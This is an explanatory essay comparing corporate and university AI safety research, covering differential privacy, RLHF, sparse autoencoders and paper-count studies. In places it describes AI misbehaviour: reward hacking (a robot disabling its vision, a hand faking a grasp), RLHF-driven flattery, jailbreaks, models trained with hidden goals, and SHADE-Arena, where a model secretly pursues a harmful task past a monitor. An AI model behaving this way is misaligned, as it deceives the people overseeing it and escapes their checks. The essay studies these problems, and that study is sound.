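The survey can still estimate the fraction p of people who have evaded tax, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 35% of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate of p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. A "yes" reveals a little about the person who gave it, but it is far from proof of evasion. If 20% of people are evaders, someone who says "yes" has a 43% chance of being one.

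Other values of ε correspond to coins with a different bias:

| ε | Largest possible ratio (e^ε) | Chance that a person's reported answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1.1 (ln 3) | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

Dwork and colleagues also found a way to get the same privacy with much less noise, if people trust an organisation to hold their true answers. The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the result. One person can change a count by at most one, so the organisation can add noise with a typical size of about 1/ε to the true total. With 1,000 people and ε at ln 3, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.3 people, compared with about 27 for the coin flips.

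The ε values of separate releases add up. If two surveys of the same people each have an ε of ln 3, some combined results could be nine times as likely for an evader as for an honest taxpayer. An organisation can therefore set a total privacy budget and stop answering questions once the budget is used up.

Differential privacy doesn't protect people from everything that others might learn about them from a study. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, who smokes. If a study links smoking to lung disease, someone who knows she smokes can infer that she is at risk, whether or not she took part in the study.

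The 2006 paper won the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, in 2017. By then Google had used the idea to collect statistics from its web browser, and Apple had used it to learn about trends among its users. The Census Bureau applied it to detailed data from the 2020 census. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" at the bureau, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The department said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. The bureau can still publish less detailed figures or withhold them. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Dwork, who is now at Harvard, replied that the order would make statistics less useful, less private, or both. Census officials later conceded that they could not publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census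 Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data, including personal details, and repeat them to users. In 2016 researchers at Google and elsewhere adapted differential privacy to neural networks. Their method limits how much any single training example can change the weights at each step, then adds noise to the combined change.

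In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and Google DeepMind used this method to train a language model with a billion parameters. They set ε at no more than 2, with a tiny extra allowance for failure. To test for memorisation, they gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even approximate, whereas every version of Gemma that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some.

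The protection made VaultGemma much less useful, roughly on par with ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge it scored 11%, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a secret that appears in many documents.

Google is still working to reduce these drawbacks. In *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, Balle and McKenna (2025) released software for this kind of training, and Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* lists an October 2026 post on private learning. Most of this research concerns trustworthiness rather than preventing large-scale harm, and a model that protects the privacy of everyone in its training data can still help someone build a weapon.

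### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Before 2016, much of the public debate about AI accidents concerned machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that this encouraged speculation, and looked for problems that researchers could already test on existing systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. They illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

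- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people don't have time to check every object.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
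- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office, and some of its habits are dangerous in a factory.

The first two happen because the designer has given the system the wrong goal. Scalable oversight is a problem when people could judge the robot's behaviour correctly but it isn't practical to do so often. Problems with safe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even if the goal is right, because the robot has to learn from limited experience.

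Side effects show why these problems needed research. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but she can't list everything else it might damage. She could instead penalise it for any change from the room's original state, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing the room. A better rule might compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But if the robot is carrying a heavy box, doing nothing could be dangerous. The designer's description of the room also matters, because a spinning fan could count as a constant part of the room or as a constant change. Amodei and colleagues suggested several approaches but didn't claim to have a solution.

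Other researchers soon designed experiments based on the list. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, includes a task in which an agent must reach a goal without doing anything irreversible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this task and calls the 2016 paper a landmark.

Later agendas changed the categories. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification covers mistakes in the goal, and robustness covers failures under new or difficult conditions. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains assurance as being able to understand a system and keep control of it, for example by turning it off. Interpretability falls under assurance, though it wasn't one of the five problems listed in 2016. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed robustness,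 monitoring, alignment and systemic safety as the categories. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that this list is broader than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and the wider setting in which people use AI.

The 2016 list also affects how people measure the field. Eight years later, Delaney and colleagues used it as one of seven main sources for the categories in their survey of company papers, so it influenced what they counted as safety research.

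*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contributed mostly a clear statement of five problems, with suggestions for experiments. It reported no experiments and solved none of the problems, many of which university researchers had already studied, as its review of earlier work acknowledged. It concentrated on accidents and left misuse, privacy and fairness to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the definitions with real cases and looked for difficulties that current frameworks don't handle well. Unlike an office robot with one designer and one clear intention, a real system may have several owners who disagree about what it is for.

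### Learning from human preferences

A year later, Christiano and Amodei, who had both joined OpenAI, helped to develop a method for training AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down. They worked with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, and their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), lists no university address for any author. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much of a numerical reward as possible, which works well for a video game with a score. The paper starts with a harder example, a robot learning to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a good scrambled egg, but there is no obvious formula for scoring one.

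The method trains two neural networks at once. One controls the robot or plays the game, and the other, the reward model, predicts how much people will like the first network's behaviour. From time to time, a person watches two clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. The computer adjusts the reward model to fit these choices and trains the first network to maximize the predicted reward. People then compare clips of its new behaviour.

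To fit the choices, the researchers needed a formula that turns rewards into a probability. Let R₁ be the total predicted reward over the first clip and R₂ the total over the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. If the difference is 3, the probability rises to about 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win.

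Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so the penalty is larger for less expected choices. If the person picks the first clip, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If she picks the second, it is about 1.31, and training changes the predicted rewards more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they may not be paying attention even when the comparison is obvious. This assumption lowers the prediction of 73% to 71% and limits all predictions to at most 95%.

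The method needed little human time. For each of eight simulated robotics tasks, people made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which took less than an hour in total. Systems learned most of the tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, and one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. On a few tasks, systems did better with human feedback than with the real score, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress.

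OpenAI later applied the method to language, replacing the pairs of clips with pairs of written answers. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It makes chatbots more helpful and, as Delaney and colleagues point out, less likely to offend users and embarrass the company.

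The method has at least three known weaknesses. One is that people can only reward what they can judge. If a model writes 2,000 lines of code with a subtle security flaw, a rater may well prefer it to a safe program that looks less polished. This is the scalable oversight problem again, and it gets worse as models become more capable.

People's mistakes also aren't always random. The 10% allowance covers carelessness but not consistent biases, and *B-Pref* (2021) warns that leaving these out of the model can lead to poor estimates of what people want. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a more honest one. The best-fitting reward for the flattering answer is then higher than for the more honest one by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A system that maximises predicted reward will flatter everyone, including the 40% who prefer the more honest answer.

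A system can learn behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people don't want. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons from people throughout training helped, because people could correct the reward model once the system began to exploit it.

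Researchers have proposed several ways around these limits. In some, AI systems do part of the rating. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against a written set of principles. Another proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person helped by many copies of a trusted AI system. Researchers train a new system to imitate the whole team, then give the person copies of the new system and repeat. Both approaches depend on the AI helpers being reliable, so researchers still need a way to check the helpers.

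### Sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope

Training on human feedback changes a model's behaviour but doesn't show how the model produces it. Interpretability researchers study this through activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal documents and the colour blue. One explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more concepts than a layer has numbers by using overlapping patterns across many numbers, one pattern for each concept.

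A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the formula for its first half. If x is a list of activations, the encoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M and b are numbers set by training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The list c is much longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero. Each entry, which researchers call a latent, measures how strongly one pattern is present. A decoder then uses c to produce x̂, an approximate copy of the original activations. In the standard version, training minimises

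‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first part measures the error in the copy, and the second gets larger as the autoencoder uses more or stronger latents. The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Suppose one description of some activations has an error of 0.1 and latents that add up to 4, while a simpler one has an error of 0.3 and latents that add up to 2. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 0.9 and 0.7, so the objective favours the simpler description. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.3 and 0.4, so it favours the more accurate one. The objective doesn't require a latent to match a concept that people would recognise, so researchers have to check that afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate the latent most.

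A single latent sometimes matches a concept well. Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found one for anger in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Adding its pattern to the model's activations made the model's writing angrier more effectively than an earlier method did. They had less success getting the model to write about weddings.

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders comes from universities. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar objective to explain how cells in the brain respond to images. Others later applied related methods to the meanings of words. In autumn 2023, researchers at Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham published results from applying sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other.

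Training one autoencoder for one layer takes fairly little computing, but studying a whole model requires many of them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) released a large free collection. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. They used a variant of the encoder that sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. They pointed out that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind said the project took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter model.

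The team then tested whether the autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the work in March 2025. They collected about 4,000 examples for training and tested the detectors on 3,850 others. The test included jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

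They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 latents did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than one that used the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered.

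The autoencoders did help in one respect, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, for instance with brackets at the end. A detector could use these differences to tell the examples apart without detecting harm itself. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by researchers at MIT and members of the DeepMind team, found that simpler methods could also spot problems like this. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

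Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of their interpretation. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a much better detector. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors work better on unfamiliar examples when they rely on only a few concepts, which isn't specific to autoencoders. He took the results to show the limits of interpretability more generally, on a task where he had seen little reason to expect it to help. He thinks interpretability is more promising where researchers can't collect examples that separate the behaviour they want from the behaviour they don't. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes.

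A team member replied that the decision was based on several failures, not just this one, and that it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for a really powerful tool. Both points seem right. The experiment provides little evidence that autoencoders can't discover something unexpected, but it is a good reason not to use them for monitoring when a method that needs fewer resources works better.

Google DeepMind continued working on the technique and later in 2025 released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This version adds transcoders, which approximate what part of a network computes, so researchers can trace how one set of concepts leads to another. The team planned to study how training changes a model, how deliberately deceptive models work, and how to interpret models that reason in writing.

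Probes were the more practical result. They worked surprisingly well for Smith and colleagues, who suggested using them for monitoring frontier models because they take little compute. By July 2026 the wider safety team had reported putting probes into production for Gemini. Shah and Dragan, who both worked on Gemma Scope, chose an even simpler method for their DeepMind Institute essay, reading a model's chain of thought. This requires no autoencoder, but it only works if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

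### How much credit belongs to the companies?

These are some of the best-known results in the field, so they are examples of what companies contributed when things went well, not of what a typical corporate research project achieves.

Companies' computing power mattered most for testing ideas at scale and turning them into tools that others could use. VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, and each training step used about 518,000 sequences, because large batches reduce the damage that noise does. Few universities could have trained it, or the full set of autoencoders in Gemma Scope. Computing power made almost no difference to the earlier work. Dwork and McSherry needed to prove theorems, and "Concrete Problems" required reading and writing, so a university could have supported either project.

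Learning from human preferences is an important exception, because the discovery was how to scale up an existing idea. Christiano and colleagues (2017) cite a long line of earlier work, much of it from universities. They say their method follows the same basic approach as that of Riad Akrour's group, which had already trained simple systems from comparisons. Earlier tasks had at most about four degrees of freedom, and researchers could choose by hand which features of the behaviour mattered. Christiano and colleagues made the idea work with neural networks on much harder tasks. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort, partly by showing people short clips instead of whole performances.

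Private data gave companies a smaller advantage. Google's researchers needed Gemma's training data to check whether VaultGemma had memorised it, a test outsiders couldn't have run. But the human preference experiments used games and simulated robots, and the theory of differential privacy required no data.

A stable team seems to have helped most with the autoencoders. Seven of the eight people who reported the negative results had worked on Gemma Scope. They knew the tools well, had time to compare them fairly with something simpler, and could change direction without applying for a new grant. A doctoral student whose thesis depended on autoencoders might have found it harder to change direction. Google also let the team publish a result that made their earlier work look less valuable, though they published it only as an informal post because they didn't think it suited a paper.

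Several researchers continued this work as they moved between labs. Martín Abadi, Ilya Mironov and Kunal Talwar had worked at Microsoft's Silicon Valley lab, which closed in 2014. Two years later, they helped adapt differential privacy to neural networks at Google. Amodei left Google for OpenAI in 2016, the year "Concrete Problems" appeared, and he and Olah later helped found Anthropic. Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Crediting each paper to the employer named on it hides how much of this knowledge belonged to a fairly small group of people, many of whom had trained at universities and would probably have worked on similar problems elsewhere.

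Others might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards. The evidence is strongest for sparse autoencoders, since two groups published within weeks of each other. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that Alexandre Evfimievski and colleagues had used the same definition of privacy in 2003, for a narrower class of methods. But the 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues extended it to general questions and connected it to the right amount of noise. Perhaps someone else would have done this within a few years, but nobody can check, and ideas often look inevitable in hindsight.

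If a university group would otherwise have published the human preference method in 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind deserve credit for making it available two years earlier, not for everything people have done with it since. The same reasoning applies to harm. The method probably helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now worry about, because it made chatbots useful enough to sell. Someone who excuses the companies because others would soon have found the method should also give them less credit for making chatbots better behaved.

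## Do corporate labs study different problems from universities?

If a company had not made a discovery, a university might soon have made it instead, depending partly on whether anyone there was working on the same problem. Several researchers have counted papers to compare what companies and universities study. Their counts suggest that companies publish relatively more on making models behave as intended and on testing them, while universities publish more on ethics and on AI's effects on society. But two of the largest counts seem to contradict each other. One found that companies devote a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than universities do, and the other found that companies devote a larger share to safety.

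### Responsible AI papers from 2010 to 2022

Ahmed, Das and colleagues found that companies do less responsible AI research than universities (*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, 2024, revised January 2026). They started with 1,771 firms with at least one US AI patent and collected nearly 680,000 peer-reviewed papers, on any subject, that the firms' staff wrote or co-wrote between 2010 and 2022. For comparison, they collected about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities in computer science.

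Researchers trained a program to sort six million papers into responsible AI, conventional AI and everything else. The 930 training examples of responsible AI came from three conferences: FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and EAAMO (on equity and access). One part of the program scored a paper's abstract, and another scored its title and the name of the journal or conference. The abstract score made up 70% of the total and the other score 30%. A paper needed a total of 0.5 to count as responsible AI, so one that scored 0.6 on the first part and 0.2 on the second fell just short, at 0.48.

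The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen papers by hand and found that the program had classified 92.4% of them correctly. A random sample probably contains very few responsible AI papers, though, so the program could have missed many of them and still scored well. Two other methods, one using a Gemini model and the other using keywords suggested by experts, gave similar results, which is more reassuring. Searching by keyword alone finds too many papers, since "fairness" also matches a paper on sharing WiFi capacity.

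Of the 519 firms that had published at least one AI paper, only about 179 (34.5%) had published any on responsible AI. That share exaggerates how much firms neglect the subject, because a firm with few AI papers could easily have none on a fairly rare subject. If one AI paper in 40 is about responsible AI, a firm that publishes ten AI papers on randomly chosen subjects has a 78% chance of having none on it, compared with 8% for a firm that publishes 100.

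The researchers therefore also compared the 100 firms and the 100 universities that had published the most AI papers. For a given number of AI papers, the firms on average still published fewer on responsible AI. But the firms varied widely, and IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates comparable to elite universities.

The gap stayed about the same when the researchers gave more weight to highly cited papers. Some firms did better on this measure, perhaps because they publish only their best work. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences between 2018 and 2022 had at least one author from industry, and six had only industry authors. Google contributed to ten of the 50 and Microsoft to nine.

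Industry's share of all papers at these conferences stayed between about 20% and 23% over those five years. At ten leading conferences on conventional AI, it rose from 29% to 37%. Ahmed and colleagues also cite Stanford's AI Index for 2022, which reported a 71% rise in a single year in the number of industry papers at leading responsible AI conferences. The number of industry papers can rise this much without increasing industry's share if the total number of papers grows at a similar rate.

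### Ethics, explanations and society

Ahmed and colleagues then compared the subjects of the responsible AI papers. They excluded papers co-written by companies and universities, which left 10,408 abstracts from universities and 391 from companies. They grouped abstracts that used similar words, estimated how common each topic was among universities and companies, and counted particular terms.

The company papers more often covered explaining models' decisions, improving their accuracy, measuring algorithmic fairness and studying how people interact with models, while the university papers more often covered moral questions, accountability, human rights, environmental costs and effects on society. Both groups studied privacy. Companies emphasised fairness according to most of the methods, but in a count of word pairs at the three conferences, the phrase "fairness metrics" appeared less often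 in company papers.

Commercial incentives probably explain some of the difference. A bank may buy a tool that explains loan decisions, but few customers will pay for an analysis of whether banks should automate those decisions. Universities also employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who write about ethics and society, while corporate research labs mostly employ computer scientists. The two groups might therefore choose different subjects even if companies had no interest in profit.

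Evidence from ordinary machine learning conferences fits this second explanation, since computer scientists write most of the papers there whoever employs them. Ahmed and colleagues found that company and university papers at such conferences covered largely similar themes. Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding studied about 10,000 papers from 2015 to 2019 and found no significant difference between companies and universities in how often they used terms related to social impact, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023).

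Hagendorff and Meding also found that universities took up fashionable technical topics roughly two years after companies. But in responsible AI, Ahmed and colleagues report that companies tended to publish on certain topics after universities had introduced them. This is some evidence that university researchers raise questions about AI's social effects that companies would otherwise study later or not at all.

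### Patents that cite responsible AI research

A company could use responsible AI research without publishing any. To look for signs of this, Ahmed and colleagues matched the papers to citations in US patents, which cite earlier work relevant to an invention. For example, an IBM patent on finding unintended bias in chatbots cites an AIES paper on the ethics of dialogue systems.

Patents rarely cite responsible AI papers. They cited 88 responsible AI papers by company authors from 2010 to 2022, compared with 7,532 of their conventional AI papers. For university authors, the numbers were 396 and 15,236. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that little responsible AI research ends up in commercial inventions.

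Patents may cite few responsible AI papers because there are few to cite. Among university papers cited in patents, the ratio of responsible AI papers to conventional ones was 2.6%. Ahmed and colleagues use a ratio of 2.5% as a reference line when comparing what organisations publish. If universities publish at about that ratio, their responsible AI papers are about as likely to be cited in patents as their conventional ones. Among company papers cited in patents, the ratio was only 1.2%, though companies also publish relatively less on responsible AI.

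Patents are also a slow and partial record. Among patents on AI alone, the researchers found citations to only three responsible AI papers from companies and 17 from universities, but that set of patents ends in 2018, the year FAccT and AIES first met. Firms can also use findings in ways they can't patent, as when Microsoft withdrew its emotion-reading software.

IBM, Microsoft and Google held the most patents that cited responsible AI papers, and they also published a lot of responsible AI research. Absorptive capacity theory would predict this, but all three file many patents, so they would probably rank near the top of most such lists anyway.

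### Topics at three leading AI companies

Ahmed and colleagues' data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they trained their program on papers from conferences where most alignment researchers do not publish. Delaney and colleagues give a better picture of alignment research in their survey of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best and predicted how the companies' interest would change.

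| Topic | Papers | Share | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking (whether systems try to gain money, influence or other resources) | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
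| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's neural networks) | 2 | 3% | Little growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms (models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them) | 1 | 1% | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety (dangers from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Little growth |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

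The survey includes no university papers, so it can't show by itself that universities study different problems. Its search found no company papers on control or multi-agent safety, two subjects that outsiders had explored. The multi-agent result is partly due to the search method. Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for whether AI systems cooperate, but the search missed the papers, in one case because the title contained none of its keywords.

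The overall shares also depend heavily on one company's interests. In the first version of the count, Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers. A correction later raised the total to 19. Treating the 24% as typical of frontier AI companies would probably mean overestimating how much interpretability research the other two published.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues tried to explain the pattern with three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Research on human feedback does all three, because it makes chatbots more helpful, less offensive, and less likely to produce text that a law might prohibit.

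Research on model organisms, at the other end of the table, may bring a company trouble. Suppose a company trains a small model to deceive its users and finds that its usual safety training doesn't stop it. Journalists might report that the company builds deceptive AI, and legislators might respond with new rules. If one of its products later deceived a customer, a court might find the company negligent because it knew about the danger. In multi-agent safety, by contrast, companies may be hard to blame. If trading systems from three companies together cause a market crash, it may be unclear which one is at fault, so none has much reason to pay for prevention.

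Some research could also make a product worse. A company might want a model to run a supply chain by making long plans and pursuing them persistently, and a method that discourages power-seeking could weaken those abilities. Safety evaluations are more attractive to companies, since governments increasingly ask for them. But a company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass. Paying an outside organisation to design the test only partly solves this, because the company may prefer to hire one that writes easier tests.

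This account fits human feedback well and interpretability less well. Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with most customers and to benefit products only indirectly. They also thought companies might fear it, because better tools would allow governments to demand explanations that are currently impossible. Yet interpretability was the second most common subject. They suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history, which they had set aside to focus on general incentives.

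They also assessed the incentives by judgement rather than measurement, and one could probably find a plausible commercial reason for almost any distribution of papers. Predictions are a fairer test, and some of the companies' publications since July 2024 bear on them.

The prediction about control looks right. Google DeepMind made control one of the two lines of defence against misalignment in its April 2025 safety plan. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published *SHADE-Arena*, a set of tests in which one model tries to complete a harmful task secretly while another tries to catch it.

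The prediction about model organisms looks wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers and others trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate the model. Three discovered the goal. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work despite the incentives, because its researchers had pioneered it. But OpenAI also took it up, and reported in June 2025 that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area could make it misbehave much more widely. Companies may therefore be less afraid of demonstrating dangers than Delaney and colleagues supposed, or they may find the results useful enough to accept the bad publicity.

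Companies have also shown some interest in multi-agent safety. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*, about the dangers of many AI systems working together. A few papers can show that companies no longer ignore a subject, but not that its share of their research has grown. Measuring that would require sorting all the newer papers into the same categories.

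### Safety papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares companies and universities directly. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers were written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, a free database. Strauss and colleagues added others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing Delaney and colleagues' list, so the two studies' counts are not fully independent.

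A program searched paper titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing". An OpenAI model then checked the results, kept 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and sorted each into one of eight categories. This definition of safety and reliability research is broader than Delaney and colleagues' because it includes bias, privacy, policy and the effects of AI products after release.

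Many of the papers had authors at several institutions. Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which credits each institution according to its share of the authors, so that no paper is counted twice. If a paper has six authors at Google, three at Stanford and one at a university outside the study, Google gets 0.6 of the paper and Stanford gets 0.3. If the paper has 200 citations, Google gets 120 of them and Stanford gets 60.

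This method gives all authors equal credit, though one may have done most of the work and another may only have commented on a draft. Studies differ in how they count people with two employers. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, so a professor who works part-time at Google counts entirely toward either Google or her university. Ahmed and colleagues tried a version that splits the credit. If that professor is one of ten authors and lists both employers, Google gets 0.05 of the paper for her.

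After this adjustment, safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities' papers. Whole counting gives about 15% and 12%, so the gap doesn't come from fractional authorship.

The companies' figure mostly describes Google. Of their 1,527 adjusted papers, 969 came from Google as a whole, which Strauss and colleagues label "Google DeepMind". Microsoft had 369, Meta and OpenAI had 64 each, and Anthropic had 62. The average can therefore hide large differences between companies. If Google had devoted 12% of its papers to safety, the same share as the universities, the other four companies would have needed a combined share of about 25% to produce the same total number of safety papers.

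The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, while universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias. But Ahmed and colleagues found company papers on bias and fairness, and Sony later published in *Nature* its test images for measuring bias, so Strauss and colleagues' claim that only academic researchers now work on ethics and bias is too strong. Sony wasn't one of the five companies, which shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of firms.

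Company papers on generative AI also received more citations, averaging 78 compared with 22 for university papers. Färber and Tampakis found the same pattern in a broader set of AI papers from the previous decade. Citation counts measure influence better than quality, since researchers may cite a paper simply because it describes a widely used model.

Citation totals can also depend on a single paper. The data from Strauss and colleagues omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 citations to about 30,700. Correcting this mistake would strengthen the conclusion that the companies' research attracts the most attention, but the mistake is also a reason to be cautious about ranking institutions whose totals are close.

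### Systems in everyday use

Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about what happens after a company releases a model. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not only the safety papers, for words linked to eight risky subjects. These words appeared in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Share of all university papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
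|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

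Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference between companies and universities in the share of papers on these subjects. The other six subjects make up about 3.2% of the university papers and 3.5% of the company papers. The gap in medicine isn't surprising, since several of these universities have medical schools. Companies did relatively more work on false statements and coding errors, both of which frustrate customers. Neither group published much on most of the other subjects.

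Searching for keywords is a rough way to measure this research. The terms for medicine were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search might miss a study of how a chatbot talks to depressed teenagers. It would also count a paper on using a language model to summarise hospital notes, even if the paper said nothing about safety. Strauss and colleagues themselves classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research.

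The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, misreads it and claims that 96% of the companies' safety research stops before deployment. If the companies' safety papers were divided among subjects in the same proportions as both groups' safety papers combined, about 32 of their 255 safety papers, or roughly 12%, covered one of the eight subjects. The other 88% weren't necessarily about models before release. Using two AI models to examine the papers on testing, Strauss and colleagues estimated that 15% to 35% of them dealt substantially with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

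Even so, the neglect appears real, and the two groups probably have different reasons for it. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated would need months of their conversation records, which usually only the company has. The company can study those records, but publishing evidence of harm could help someone sue it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of such data and giving auditors fuller access, with some legal protection for companies that share it.

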